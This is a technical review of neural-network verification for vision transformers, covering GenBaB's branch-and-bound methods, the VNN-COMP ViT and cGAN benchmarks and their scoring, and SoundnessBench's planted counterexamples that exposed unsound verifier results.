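For the operations in attention, the best points are easy to work out by hand. With the product planes described earlier, the volume between the upper and lower planes is half the square of the rectangle's area:

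$$\tfrac12\,(u_x-l_x)^2\,(u_y-l_y)^2 .$$

Cutting the range of $x$ into pieces of length $a$ and $b$ replaces $(u_x-l_x)^2$ with $a^2+b^2$, which is smallest when the pieces are equal. So the best branching point for a product is the midpoint, wherever the range lies. Tuning the planes doesn't change this, since every interpolated plane has the same average gap.

The exponential is nearly as simple. On $[-1,1]$, the area between the chord above and the midpoint tangent below is 1.09. Splitting at zero reduces the total area to 0.288, and splitting at the best point, about 0.16, reduces it to 0.266.

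The reciprocal is the exception. With a chord and a midpoint tangent again as the bounds, its best branching point is the geometric mean of the two ends, $\sqrt{l\,u}$. For a sum of exponentials between 1.104 and 8.155, the geometric mean is about 3.0 and the midpoint is 4.6. Branching at the geometric mean reduces the area between the bounds from 2.10 to 0.50, while branching at the midpoint reduces it to 0.79.

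GenBaB looks up branching points in a precomputed table instead of deriving such formulas. To build the table before verification, it tries many branching points for every pair of range ends between −5 and 5 and stores the best ones. Shi and colleagues use steps of 0.01 for operations with one input, which gives a 4-megabyte table, and 0.1 for operations with two, which gives an 800-megabyte table. During a proof, the verifier uses the entry closest to the current range, or the midpoint if the table gives no valid point. Preparing the table for a vision transformer took 746 seconds, but the same table can be used for any number of images.

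In three sets of 100 instances on feedforward networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the optimised branching points raised the number of proofs from 74 to 82, from 59 to 65 and from 36 to 39. On sigmoid and tanh networks they added at most one proof. Shi and colleagues did not run this comparison on vision transformers. Queries, keys, values and attention weights are used only in products, so the table cannot improve on the midpoint for them, and any benefit would have to come from softmax or normalisation.

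### Which quantity to split

GenBaB chooses which quantity to split by estimating the resulting bounds with a rule called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts. Trying every split and computing the bounds would be the most reliable way to choose, but it would use up the time limit.

During the initial run, the verifier bounds every internal quantity by linear functions of the input. It keeps these functions. For quantity $\hat x_j$ they are

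$$\underline{\hat a}_j\,x+\underline{\hat c}_j\;\le\;\hat x_j\;\le\;\overline{\hat a}_j\,x+\overline{\hat c}_j .$$

Now consider a trial split of $\hat x_j$. Because all other ranges stay as they are, only the lines for the operations that $\hat x_j$ feeds directly will change. The verifier can reuse its stored bounds down to those operations and propagate through them once, which for half $k$ of the split gives

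$$h\;\ge\;A^{(k)}\hat x_j+c^{(k)} .$$

The constant $c^{(k)}$ collects the contributions of all the other quantities. An exact bound would require carrying the result on through every remaining layer. The shortcut is to substitute the stored functions instead:

$$h\;\ge\;\bigl(A^{(k)}_+\underline{\hat a}_j+A^{(k)}_-\overline{\hat a}_j\bigr)x+A^{(k)}_+\underline{\hat c}_j+A^{(k)}_-\overline{\hat c}_j+c^{(k)} .$$

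As before, the subscripts $+$ and $-$ mark the positive and negative coefficients. The score for that half is the minimum of the right-hand side over the pixel ball, which has the usual closed form. In the early version, the verifier picks the quantity whose worse half has the highest score.

Suppose a trial split gives $h\ge0.3-0.5\,\hat x_j$ for one half, and the stored upper function is $\hat x_j\le0.4+0.2\,x$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$. Substituting gives $h\ge0.1-0.1\,x$, so the score is 0. A rule that ignored the term in $\hat x_j$ would score this half at 0.3, which would indicate that a proof is likely.

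BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, discards linear terms in a similar way. Shi and colleagues adapted it to other functions and compared it with the new rule, splitting at midpoints with both. On a four-layer sine network, the adapted rule led to 9 proofs and the new one to 56. On a sigmoid network of the same size, the counts were 34 and 57. Of the four vision transformers, only the third showed a clear gain. The early version reached 13, 32, 20 and 22 proofs on them with the adapted rule and 15, 34, 28 and 24 with the new one.

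A bad score can't make a proof unsound, because the verifier uses the score only to choose what to split and then computes a valid bound for each half.

### Whether the search always finishes

Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks, but exponentials and products remain nonlinear after every split, so proving completeness for softmax networks requires a different argument.

Suppose a property holds with a smallest margin of $\delta>0$. The gaps left by the lines and planes shrink as the ranges shrink, so if the verifier splits every range into small enough pieces, the total error in each part is less than $\delta$ and every part gets a positive bound. The network has finitely many ranges and each needs finitely many pieces, so the search ends.

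This argument assumes unlimited time, exact arithmetic and multipliers that exclude the inputs belonging to other parts. It also assumes that the verifier eventually splits every range that needs it, which GenBaB's rule of picking the split that looks most useful does not guarantee. Shi and colleagues do not claim completeness. GenBaB therefore approaches completeness at best, and only for properties with a positive $\delta$. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the bounds can approach zero forever without becoming positive. If the property is false, splitting cannot prove it, and an attack has to find the counterexample.

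The guarantee is only theoretical anyway, because it requires too many pieces. The largest error of a product plane is the product of the two factors' range widths, so cutting it to a hundredth requires splitting each range into ten pieces, which gives 100 rectangles for a single product. The 32-word head described earlier has 65,536 products in its attention scores alone.

A search that splits only ReLUs is incomplete even with unlimited time. Once it has split every ReLU whose input range includes zero, it has nothing left to split, and the linear bounds inside attention are still those from the initial run.

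### Four small vision transformers

Shi and colleagues trained four vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with one or two layers, three or six heads, and ReLU in the feed-forward parts. They used adversarial examples from PGD attacks with a radius of 1/255, because networks trained normally are so fragile that proofs work only at much smaller radii. The proofs cover changes to all pixels within the same radius in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

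The paper does not give the width, number of parameters or type of normalisation of these networks. But it lists squares and square roots among their nonlinear operations, and neither softmax nor ReLU requires these. The networks therefore probably divide by a standard deviation, a step that Shi and colleagues removed from most of their text classifiers in 2020 because it made the bounds so loose. If so, the division did not prevent proofs here. The two settings differ in training, input and perturbation, however, so the results don't show how much the division still loosens the bounds.

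The instances are hard cases, because Shi and colleagues removed every image that plain CROWN could already certify and every image on which a PGD attack succeeded. They set a limit of 100 images per network, but fewer than 100 remained for each of the four networks. GenBaB ran for up to 300 seconds per instance on one GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017.

| Verifier | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
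|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α-CROWN, no branching | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Splitting ReLUs only | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| GenBaB | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 |
| Survived the attack | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 |

GenBaB proved 242 of the 300 instances for which the attack found no counterexample, while α-CROWN without branching proved 22. The share GenBaB proved ranges from 73% on the smallest network to 90% on the one with two layers and three heads. The other 58 instances may be true properties that the verifier could not prove in time or false ones that the attack missed.

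These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the table leaves out the easy images, which would raise the share, and the broken and misclassified ones, which would lower it. Shi and colleagues describe filtering the CIFAR-10 test set. If they started with all 10,000 images, under 1% were left for each network. They don't report how many images they started with or how accurate the networks are.

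The selection also disadvantages DeepT, because the table includes only instances on which CROWN fails and so leaves out any that both methods can prove. DeepT's two proofs therefore show that zonotopes rarely succeed where plain linear bounds fail on these networks, but not that DeepT can certify almost nothing on them. DeepT also has no branching, so it can't use the 300 seconds to refine its answer.

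### Nearly all the gain comes from splitting ReLUs

General branching proves only a few more instances than ReLU branching on these transformers. Branching on ReLUs alone (the ReLU-only row) proves 235 instances, and also branching on every operation in attention and normalisation raises this to 242, a gain of two instances on three of the networks and one on the other. Comparing GenBaB only with a verifier that never branches therefore overstates the benefit of general branching.

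ReLU branching is also the fairer baseline, because α,β-CROWN already supported it. The new scoring rule doesn't explain the difference either, because the ReLU-only search proved the same number of instances on each of the four networks with the new rule as with FSB, α,β-CROWN's default rule for ReLUs.

A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain GenBaB's small gain. The ReLU-only search left unproved 65 instances that had survived the attack, and GenBaB proved only seven more in total. On the smallest network, 20 were left and GenBaB proved two more. Fewer than 65 might be provable, since a stronger attack could break some of them, but Shi and colleagues didn't try one.

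A better explanation is that the errors scale differently with the width of the range. If every range has width 0.1, the upper line for a ReLU with range $[-0.05,\,0.05]$ is 0.025 above the curve at zero. An interpolated product plane is off by 0.0025 at the centre of its rectangle, and the chord of an exponential near zero is off by about 0.00125. Halving all the ranges halves the ReLU error and quarters the other two. At a small radius such as 1/255, the ReLUs whose ranges include zero may therefore cause most of the slack, even though attention contains far more operations.

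A ReLU split is also more effective because it makes the ReLU exactly linear in both halves, while splitting a product at the midpoint of one factor only halves the gap between its linear bounds in each half. GenBaB keeps the other ranges fixed, so narrowing the range of a score does not change the linear bounds on the later steps of softmax.

The LSTMs in the same paper partly test whether splitting products is as powerful as splitting ReLUs, because they are recurrent networks built from sigmoids, tanh functions and products, with no ReLUs. On two CIFAR-10 LSTMs with 100 instances each, branching raised the number of verified instances only from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14. One would expect larger gains if the two kinds of splitting were equally powerful, though the LSTM bounds may simply start further from a proof. Results on small synthetic attention blocks also suggest that splitting products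 is less powerful, because the branch-and-bound run by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved at most one more case out of 24 than α-CROWN.

In the early version, general branching proved only 15, 34, 28 and 24 vision-transformer instances. The total of 101 is fewer than half of what the later ReLU-only search proved, so being able to split attention did not help much when the rest of the search was weak. The networks in the two versions are probably the same, because the tables have the same attack limits and the same counts for DeepT and for α-CROWN without branching, although the versions state different learning rates for training.

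Shi and colleagues don't explain the jump from 101 to 242. Optimised branching points can't be the main reason, since the ReLU-only search doesn't use them. A general improvement in splitting curved functions doesn't explain it either, because on the two CIFAR-10 LSTMs the early version proved 25 and 15, slightly more than the later one.

A change in how the search splits ReLUs would fit all these numbers. The early version cut ranges into equal pieces, mainly three for networks without ReLUs. If it did the same to the ReLUs of the vision transformers, many of its splits were poor. For example, cutting $[-1,3]$ into thirds leaves a piece from −1 to 0.33, on which the ReLU is still bent, while a single cut at zero makes the ReLU linear on both pieces. But the text doesn't describe how the early version treated these networks, and other changes to the software could have had the same effect.

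The published counts don't show how often GenBaB split inside attention. If its scores nearly always ranked ReLUs first, the two searches were almost the same, and the small difference between their results is little evidence of what attention splits can do. If it often split inside attention, those splits were mostly a poor use of the 300 seconds.

### Larger radii and the attention networks of Wei and colleagues

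If small ranges are the reason why ReLUs dominate, attention splits should matter more at larger radii. Shi and colleagues tested radii of 2/255 and 8/255, but only on feedforward networks with four layers of 100 neurons. The numbers of proofs without and with branching were:

| Activation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
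| Sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
| GeLU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

Branching still helps at 8/255, but for every activation except the sigmoid it adds much less than at 1/255, and for GeLU it adds almost nothing. With wider ranges, each split can help more, but more splits are needed within the same time limit. No one has tested whether attention splits would matter more or less in a vision transformer at 2/255.

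The nearest evidence comes from the MNIST attention networks that Wei and colleagues published in 2023, each with a ReLU layer followed by one attention layer. Shi and colleagues reran them on the same 500 test images with a pixel radius of 0.02, about five times 1/255:

| Verifier | Small | Medium | Big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best softmax bounds of 2023 | 406 | 358 | 206 |
| α-CROWN, no branching | 444 | 388 | 176 |
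| GenBaB | 450 | 455 | 232 |
| Not ruled out by the attack | 463 | 479 | 482 |

The last row gives the attack results missing from the 2023 experiments. On the big network, attacks broke only 18 of the 500 images, while the 2023 bounds certified 206. Unless a stronger attack would break many more images, most of the failures to certify at this radius come from loose bounds rather than real adversarial examples.

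The big network is also the only one where tuned linear bounds, before branching, do worse than the 2023 bounds, which treat softmax as a single function. On the two smaller networks, the tuned bounds do much better. This suggests that softmax causes a substantial part of the slack in the big network, unlike in the vision transformers at 1/255, though there is no ReLU-only run to confirm it.

GenBaB outperforms the 2023 bounds on all three networks. It closes about three quarters of the gap between α-CROWN and the attack limit on the medium network, but less than a fifth on the big one, where it leaves 250 images undecided. GenBaB's splitting rules work with any linear bounds, so a verifier could run the same search with the tighter softmax bounds. Shi and colleagues suggest such combinations but have not tested one on these networks.

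## How the competition's vision-transformer benchmarks are built

When Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB, they trained the vision transformers, selected the images and ran the rival verifiers themselves. In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), the organisers run the tools. The competition added a vision-transformer benchmark, called ViT, in 2023 and still used it in 2026. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and based it on their GenBaB work.

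### Rules and scoring

All teams receive the networks in ONNX, a standard format for neural networks, and the properties in VNN-LIB, a standard format for specifications. They submit scripts that install and start their tools, which the organisers run on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of several equally priced machine types, some with a graphics card and one with more processor cores instead.

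A benchmark is a set of related instances. Its proposer sets the time limits, which may total at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and scores zero for a timeout. Finishing early earns no extra points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

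With these numbers, guessing raises a tool's score on average only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) explains how they settle disagreements between tools. A tool that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the counterexample is valid, any tool that answered "proved" was wrong. If no tool supplies a valid one, the "proved" answers count as correct.

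The organisers tightened their check on counterexamples in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the input must now lie exactly within the allowed set, with no tolerance for rounding. If the network's output on that input comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that found it still earns the full 10 points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that answered "proved". Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points.

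### The two networks

The benchmark has two networks, whose names give the training method, the number of layers, the number of heads and the patch size:

| Network | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Layers | Heads | Patch size in pixels | Training radius | Weight of the interval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD_2_3_16 | 59.78% | 2 | 3 | 16 × 16 | 2/255 | 0 |
| IBP_3_3_8 | 62.21% | 3 | 3 | 8 × 8 | 1/255 | 0.01 |

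The competition's vision transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in the version of GPT-2 discussed earlier. The α,β-CROWN team kept them shallow and narrow because vision transformers are hard to verify.

Smaller patches greatly increase the number of attention scores. A 32-by-32 image divides into four 16-by-16 patches or sixteen 8-by-8 patches, so each head computes at least 16 scores in the first network and at least 256 in the second. Across all layers and heads, the totals are at least 96 and 2,304.

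Both networks keep the ordinary softmax but use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. Once the network is in use, batch normalisation relies on a fixed mean and standard deviation from training. It is then a linear operation and avoids the division that made the 2020 text classifiers with standard normalisation so hard to verify. (GenBaB's four vision transformers may have had the same replacement, despite the square roots mentioned earlier.)

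### How training affects the bounds

PGD training, which Shi and colleagues also used for GenBaB's vision transformers, makes more of the robustness properties true but does not directly make them easier to prove. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training computes plain interval bounds on the network's outputs and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose one network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and another computes

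$$5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

using two separate neurons. The outputs are identical, so an attack finds nothing to choose between them. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, however, interval bounds give $[0,1]$ for the first and $[-4,5]$ for the second. Linear bounds suffer too. With zero as the lower line for each ReLU, they give a minimum of 0 for the first network and −4 for the second. An interval loss penalises the second set of weights, and the resulting change helps verifiers that never use interval bounds themselves.

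IBP_3_3_8 was trained mainly on PGD examples, with a weight of only 0.01 on the interval loss. Comparing it with PGD_2_3_16 doesn't isolate the effect of that loss, because the two networks also differ in depth, patch size and training radius. The attacks used to train PGD_2_3_16 could change each pixel by twice as much as the property allows, which should help it by leaving larger margins at 1/255.

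A benchmark from the CORA team, who built the zonotope tool, allows a cleaner comparison. Its networks share one architecture, trained in three ways on each of three image datasets, but they are fully connected and have no attention.

### The filter and certified accuracy

Each instance is a CIFAR-10 image with a pixel radius of 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team used the same kind of filter as the GenBaB paper, removing images that a PGD attack broke and images that a plain CROWN-like method could easily prove. The attack took 100 steps from each of up to 1,000 starting points. For each network, the team then drew 100 of the remaining images at random. The time limit is 100 seconds per instance, a third of the limit in the GenBaB paper. At that limit, the 200 instances can take 5.6 of the six hours allowed.

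The share of these instances that a verifier proves is not its certified accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Take two hypothetical networks, each tested on 10,000 images:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Broken by the attack | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Proved by plain CROWN | 3,000 | 4,200 |
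| Left after the filter | 1,500 | 300 |
| Share of these proved by a stronger verifier | 80% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy | 42.0% | 43.2% |

The verifier looks twice as good on network A, but it certifies slightly more images on network B. Neither competition report gives the number of images removed at each step, so readers can't do this conversion for the real networks. The clean accuracies give only upper bounds on certified accuracy, 59.78% for one network and 62.21% for the other.

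Another competition benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, does include the full counts. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255, and 6.58% of its images timed out. Across the six networks, the timeout rate ranged from 1.32% to 14.33%. But the benchmark uses ten images per network and always includes three that timed out, so very hard instances make up 30% of each network's sample, however rare they are in the full test set.

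### Why wrong "proved" answers can go unnoticed

The organisers can penalise a wrong "proved" answer only if some tool finds a counterexample. The filter has already removed the images where a fairly strong attack found one. If a false property remains, its counterexamples are probably hard to find, and the competing tools are likely to miss them too.

A program that answers "proved" every time without computing anything would get the maximum of 2,000 points on the ViT benchmark if no tool found a counterexample. The same team's CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses convolutional networks, is much less vulnerable to this strategy. The team also removed images that plain CROWN could prove from that benchmark, but deliberately kept instances with known adversarial examples, which make up about 18% of the benchmark, or about 36 of its 200 instances. If the other tools found these counterexamples,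 the same program would earn 1,640 points and lose 5,400.

In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a verifier developed at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reported a proof for every instance of the ViT benchmark, and no participant could falsify any of the instances. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that Marabou's results were unsound. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou first computed bounds and then used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to search for an input that violates the property. Gurobi could report that none existed even where counterexamples were expected. Only two of the seven competing tools had entered this benchmark, which left little opportunity to cross-check the results.

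In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) criticise the competition for assuming that verifiers are sound even though researchers keep finding bugs in them. The α,β-CROWN team also warns, in its description of the benchmark in the 2026 report, that the instances may not reveal soundness errors.

### Planting counterexamples

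One way to find bugs in verifiers is to test them on networks for which the property is known to be false. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) builds such networks by training them to misclassify one chosen point near each of several inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. A verifier that reports the property as proved for any of those inputs must contain a bug.

They start with random inputs and random labels from two classes. For half of the inputs, they choose a perturbation in which every coordinate moves by 98% to 100% of the allowed radius, so the planted point $x'$ lies near a corner of the box. If $y$ is the correct class and $y'$ the wrong one, the first part of the training loss is in essence

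$$\max\{0,\;f_y(x')-f_{y'}(x')+0.01\}.$$

The printed formula evaluates $f_y$ at the original input. This is apparently a mistake, because a counterexample depends on both outputs at $x'$. The loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

The second part is adversarial training on all the inputs, which works against the first. Training only on the latest attack tends to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues train on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds. In their tests on small convolutional networks, this kept between 5.8 and 10 out of 10 counterexamples hidden on average, while training without the earlier perturbations produced no hidden counterexamples.

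Finally, they attack each trained network again with 5,000 PGD steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. They keep only the counterexamples that none of these attacks find, which leaves 206 instances across 26 networks. The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

Two of the networks are small vision transformers with two heads and a width of 16. Their inputs are 5-by-5 images with one or three colour channels, and each pixel is its own patch. Gradient attacks found none of the ten planted counterexamples in either network. In the three-channel network, the nearest correctly classified point was on average about 0.0007 from the counterexample, while the perturbation radius was 0.2. The misclassified regions are therefore tiny, which explains why the attacks miss them.

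### What SoundnessBench found

The 2023 version of Marabou reported 9 of the 10 false properties as proven on one vision transformer and all 10 on the other. Its developers suspect the errors come from the interaction with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, made no false claims on the transformers. But they also proved none of the 20 properties without planted counterexamples, and a tool that always times out would get the same result. So the test gives little evidence that their attention bounds are free of bugs.

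Both tools did give false results on convolutional networks with average pooling. One network had nine properties with hidden counterexamples, and both tools "proved" all nine when they split the inputs of activation functions. The bug was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. It treated the pooling window as always moving by its own width, which was not true of these networks. Two tools can therefore agree because they make the same mistake. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Three of the people who built SoundnessBench also wrote the GenBaB paper, so they found a bug in their own group's verifier.

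The test can miss milder bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the perturbation radius and all internal ranges towards their unperturbed values. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only after they shrank the ranges by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. In another experiment, they made branch-and-bound discard new subproblems at random. Neither tool produced a false claim until it discarded at least 38% of them.

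The version of SoundnessBench used in the 2025 competition left out the benchmark's transformers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes that version as having a simple feedforward network and only false properties. The 2026 version added a residual network and had planted counterexamples in only some instances, but still had no attention layer. SAT ReLU, another 2026 benchmark with known answers, also consists only of ReLU networks. Neither benchmark can expose softmax errors in a verifier that handles ReLU correctly.

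Troxell and colleagues construct the opposite kind of instance, where the property is known to be true, and they include softmax attention. For a single head, they choose a radius small enough that the highest attention score in each row stays the highest. They then bound how far the head's output can move. With $n$ tokens, a constant $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ for the attention head and a constant $L_h$ that limits how fast the later layers can change each class output, the prediction is safe if the unperturbed margin exceeds

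$$2\,L_h\sqrt n\,L_{\mathrm{attn}}\,\epsilon .$$

The factor of 2 is there because the correct class's score can fall while its rival's rises. These instances show whether a verifier fails to prove something true, but they can't show whether it would claim to prove something false, because "proved" is the correct answer for every instance.

### Does the filter favour the proposers?

The α,β-CROWN team trained the networks, set the time limit and designed the filter for a benchmark on which its own tool competes. The filter removes some of that tool's easiest points, since α,β-CROWN starts with linear bound propagation and branches only when that fails. It also removes images that plain CROWN can prove but a zonotope verifier can't, and keeps images that the zonotope verifier can prove but plain CROWN can't.

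The filter does, however, favour a branch-and-bound tool such as α,β-CROWN over tools that rely on a single pass of linear bounds. In the hypothetical network A, 4,500 images survive the attack and plain CROWN proves 3,000 of them. Suppose two other tools also prove those 3,000, and that one uses branch-and-bound to prove 80% of the remaining images while the other, simpler tool proves 5%. In a random sample of 100 from the 4,500, they would prove about 93 and 68 images, which rescale to scores of 100 and 73. In a sample of 100 filtered images, they would prove about 80 and 5, which rescale to 100 and 6.

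So the filter measures what a verifier adds to plain CROWN, which is useful for developers but exaggerates the difference between tools on ordinary images. It also does not remove the advantage of having developed a method on similar networks. In 2023, teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which prevented tuning to individual images, but the α,β-CROWN team had already gained experience with small vision transformers.

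### An image generator with five inputs

The competition's cGAN benchmark, from researchers at Stony Brook University, also includes a vision transformer but poses a different kind of problem. In this conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a discriminator scores how real the image looks and estimates the distance.

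The benchmark joins an image generator and a distance estimator into one network. Its inputs are the requested distance and four noise values that control the surroundings. Each property lets all five inputs vary within small ranges and requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance. The images are internal to the network, so the properties don't perturb their pixels directly.

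The 2026 version has eight networks, some convolutional and some with a vision transformer. They range from 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and the largest has about 900 times as many parameters as the larger network in the ViT benchmark. There are 21 instances, with an average time limit of about 17 minutes.

Although the networks are large, a verifier can split the input itself here. Cutting each of the five input ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 small boxes, and the verifier can focus its computation on the ones that are hardest to prove. It lacks this option for CIFAR-10, because cutting the range of each of an image's 3,072 pixel values just once would give $2^{3072}$ boxes.

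Input splitting also suits attention because a verifier that splits the input and recomputes the bounds can narrow both factors of every product term at once. GenBaB's splits inside the network leave the other ranges unchanged. PyRAT used input splitting on small problems in 2023, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also offer it.

Searching for counterexamples is easier as well. A grid with 20 values for each input has 3.2 million points, so a tool can cover the whole input set fairly densely. Such a grid is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, so an attack there has to rely on gradients. Wrong "proved" answers are therefore more likely to be caught on cGAN. For the same reasons, a proof for the cGAN transformer is weak evidence that a verifier can handle a vision transformer whose pixels all vary independently.
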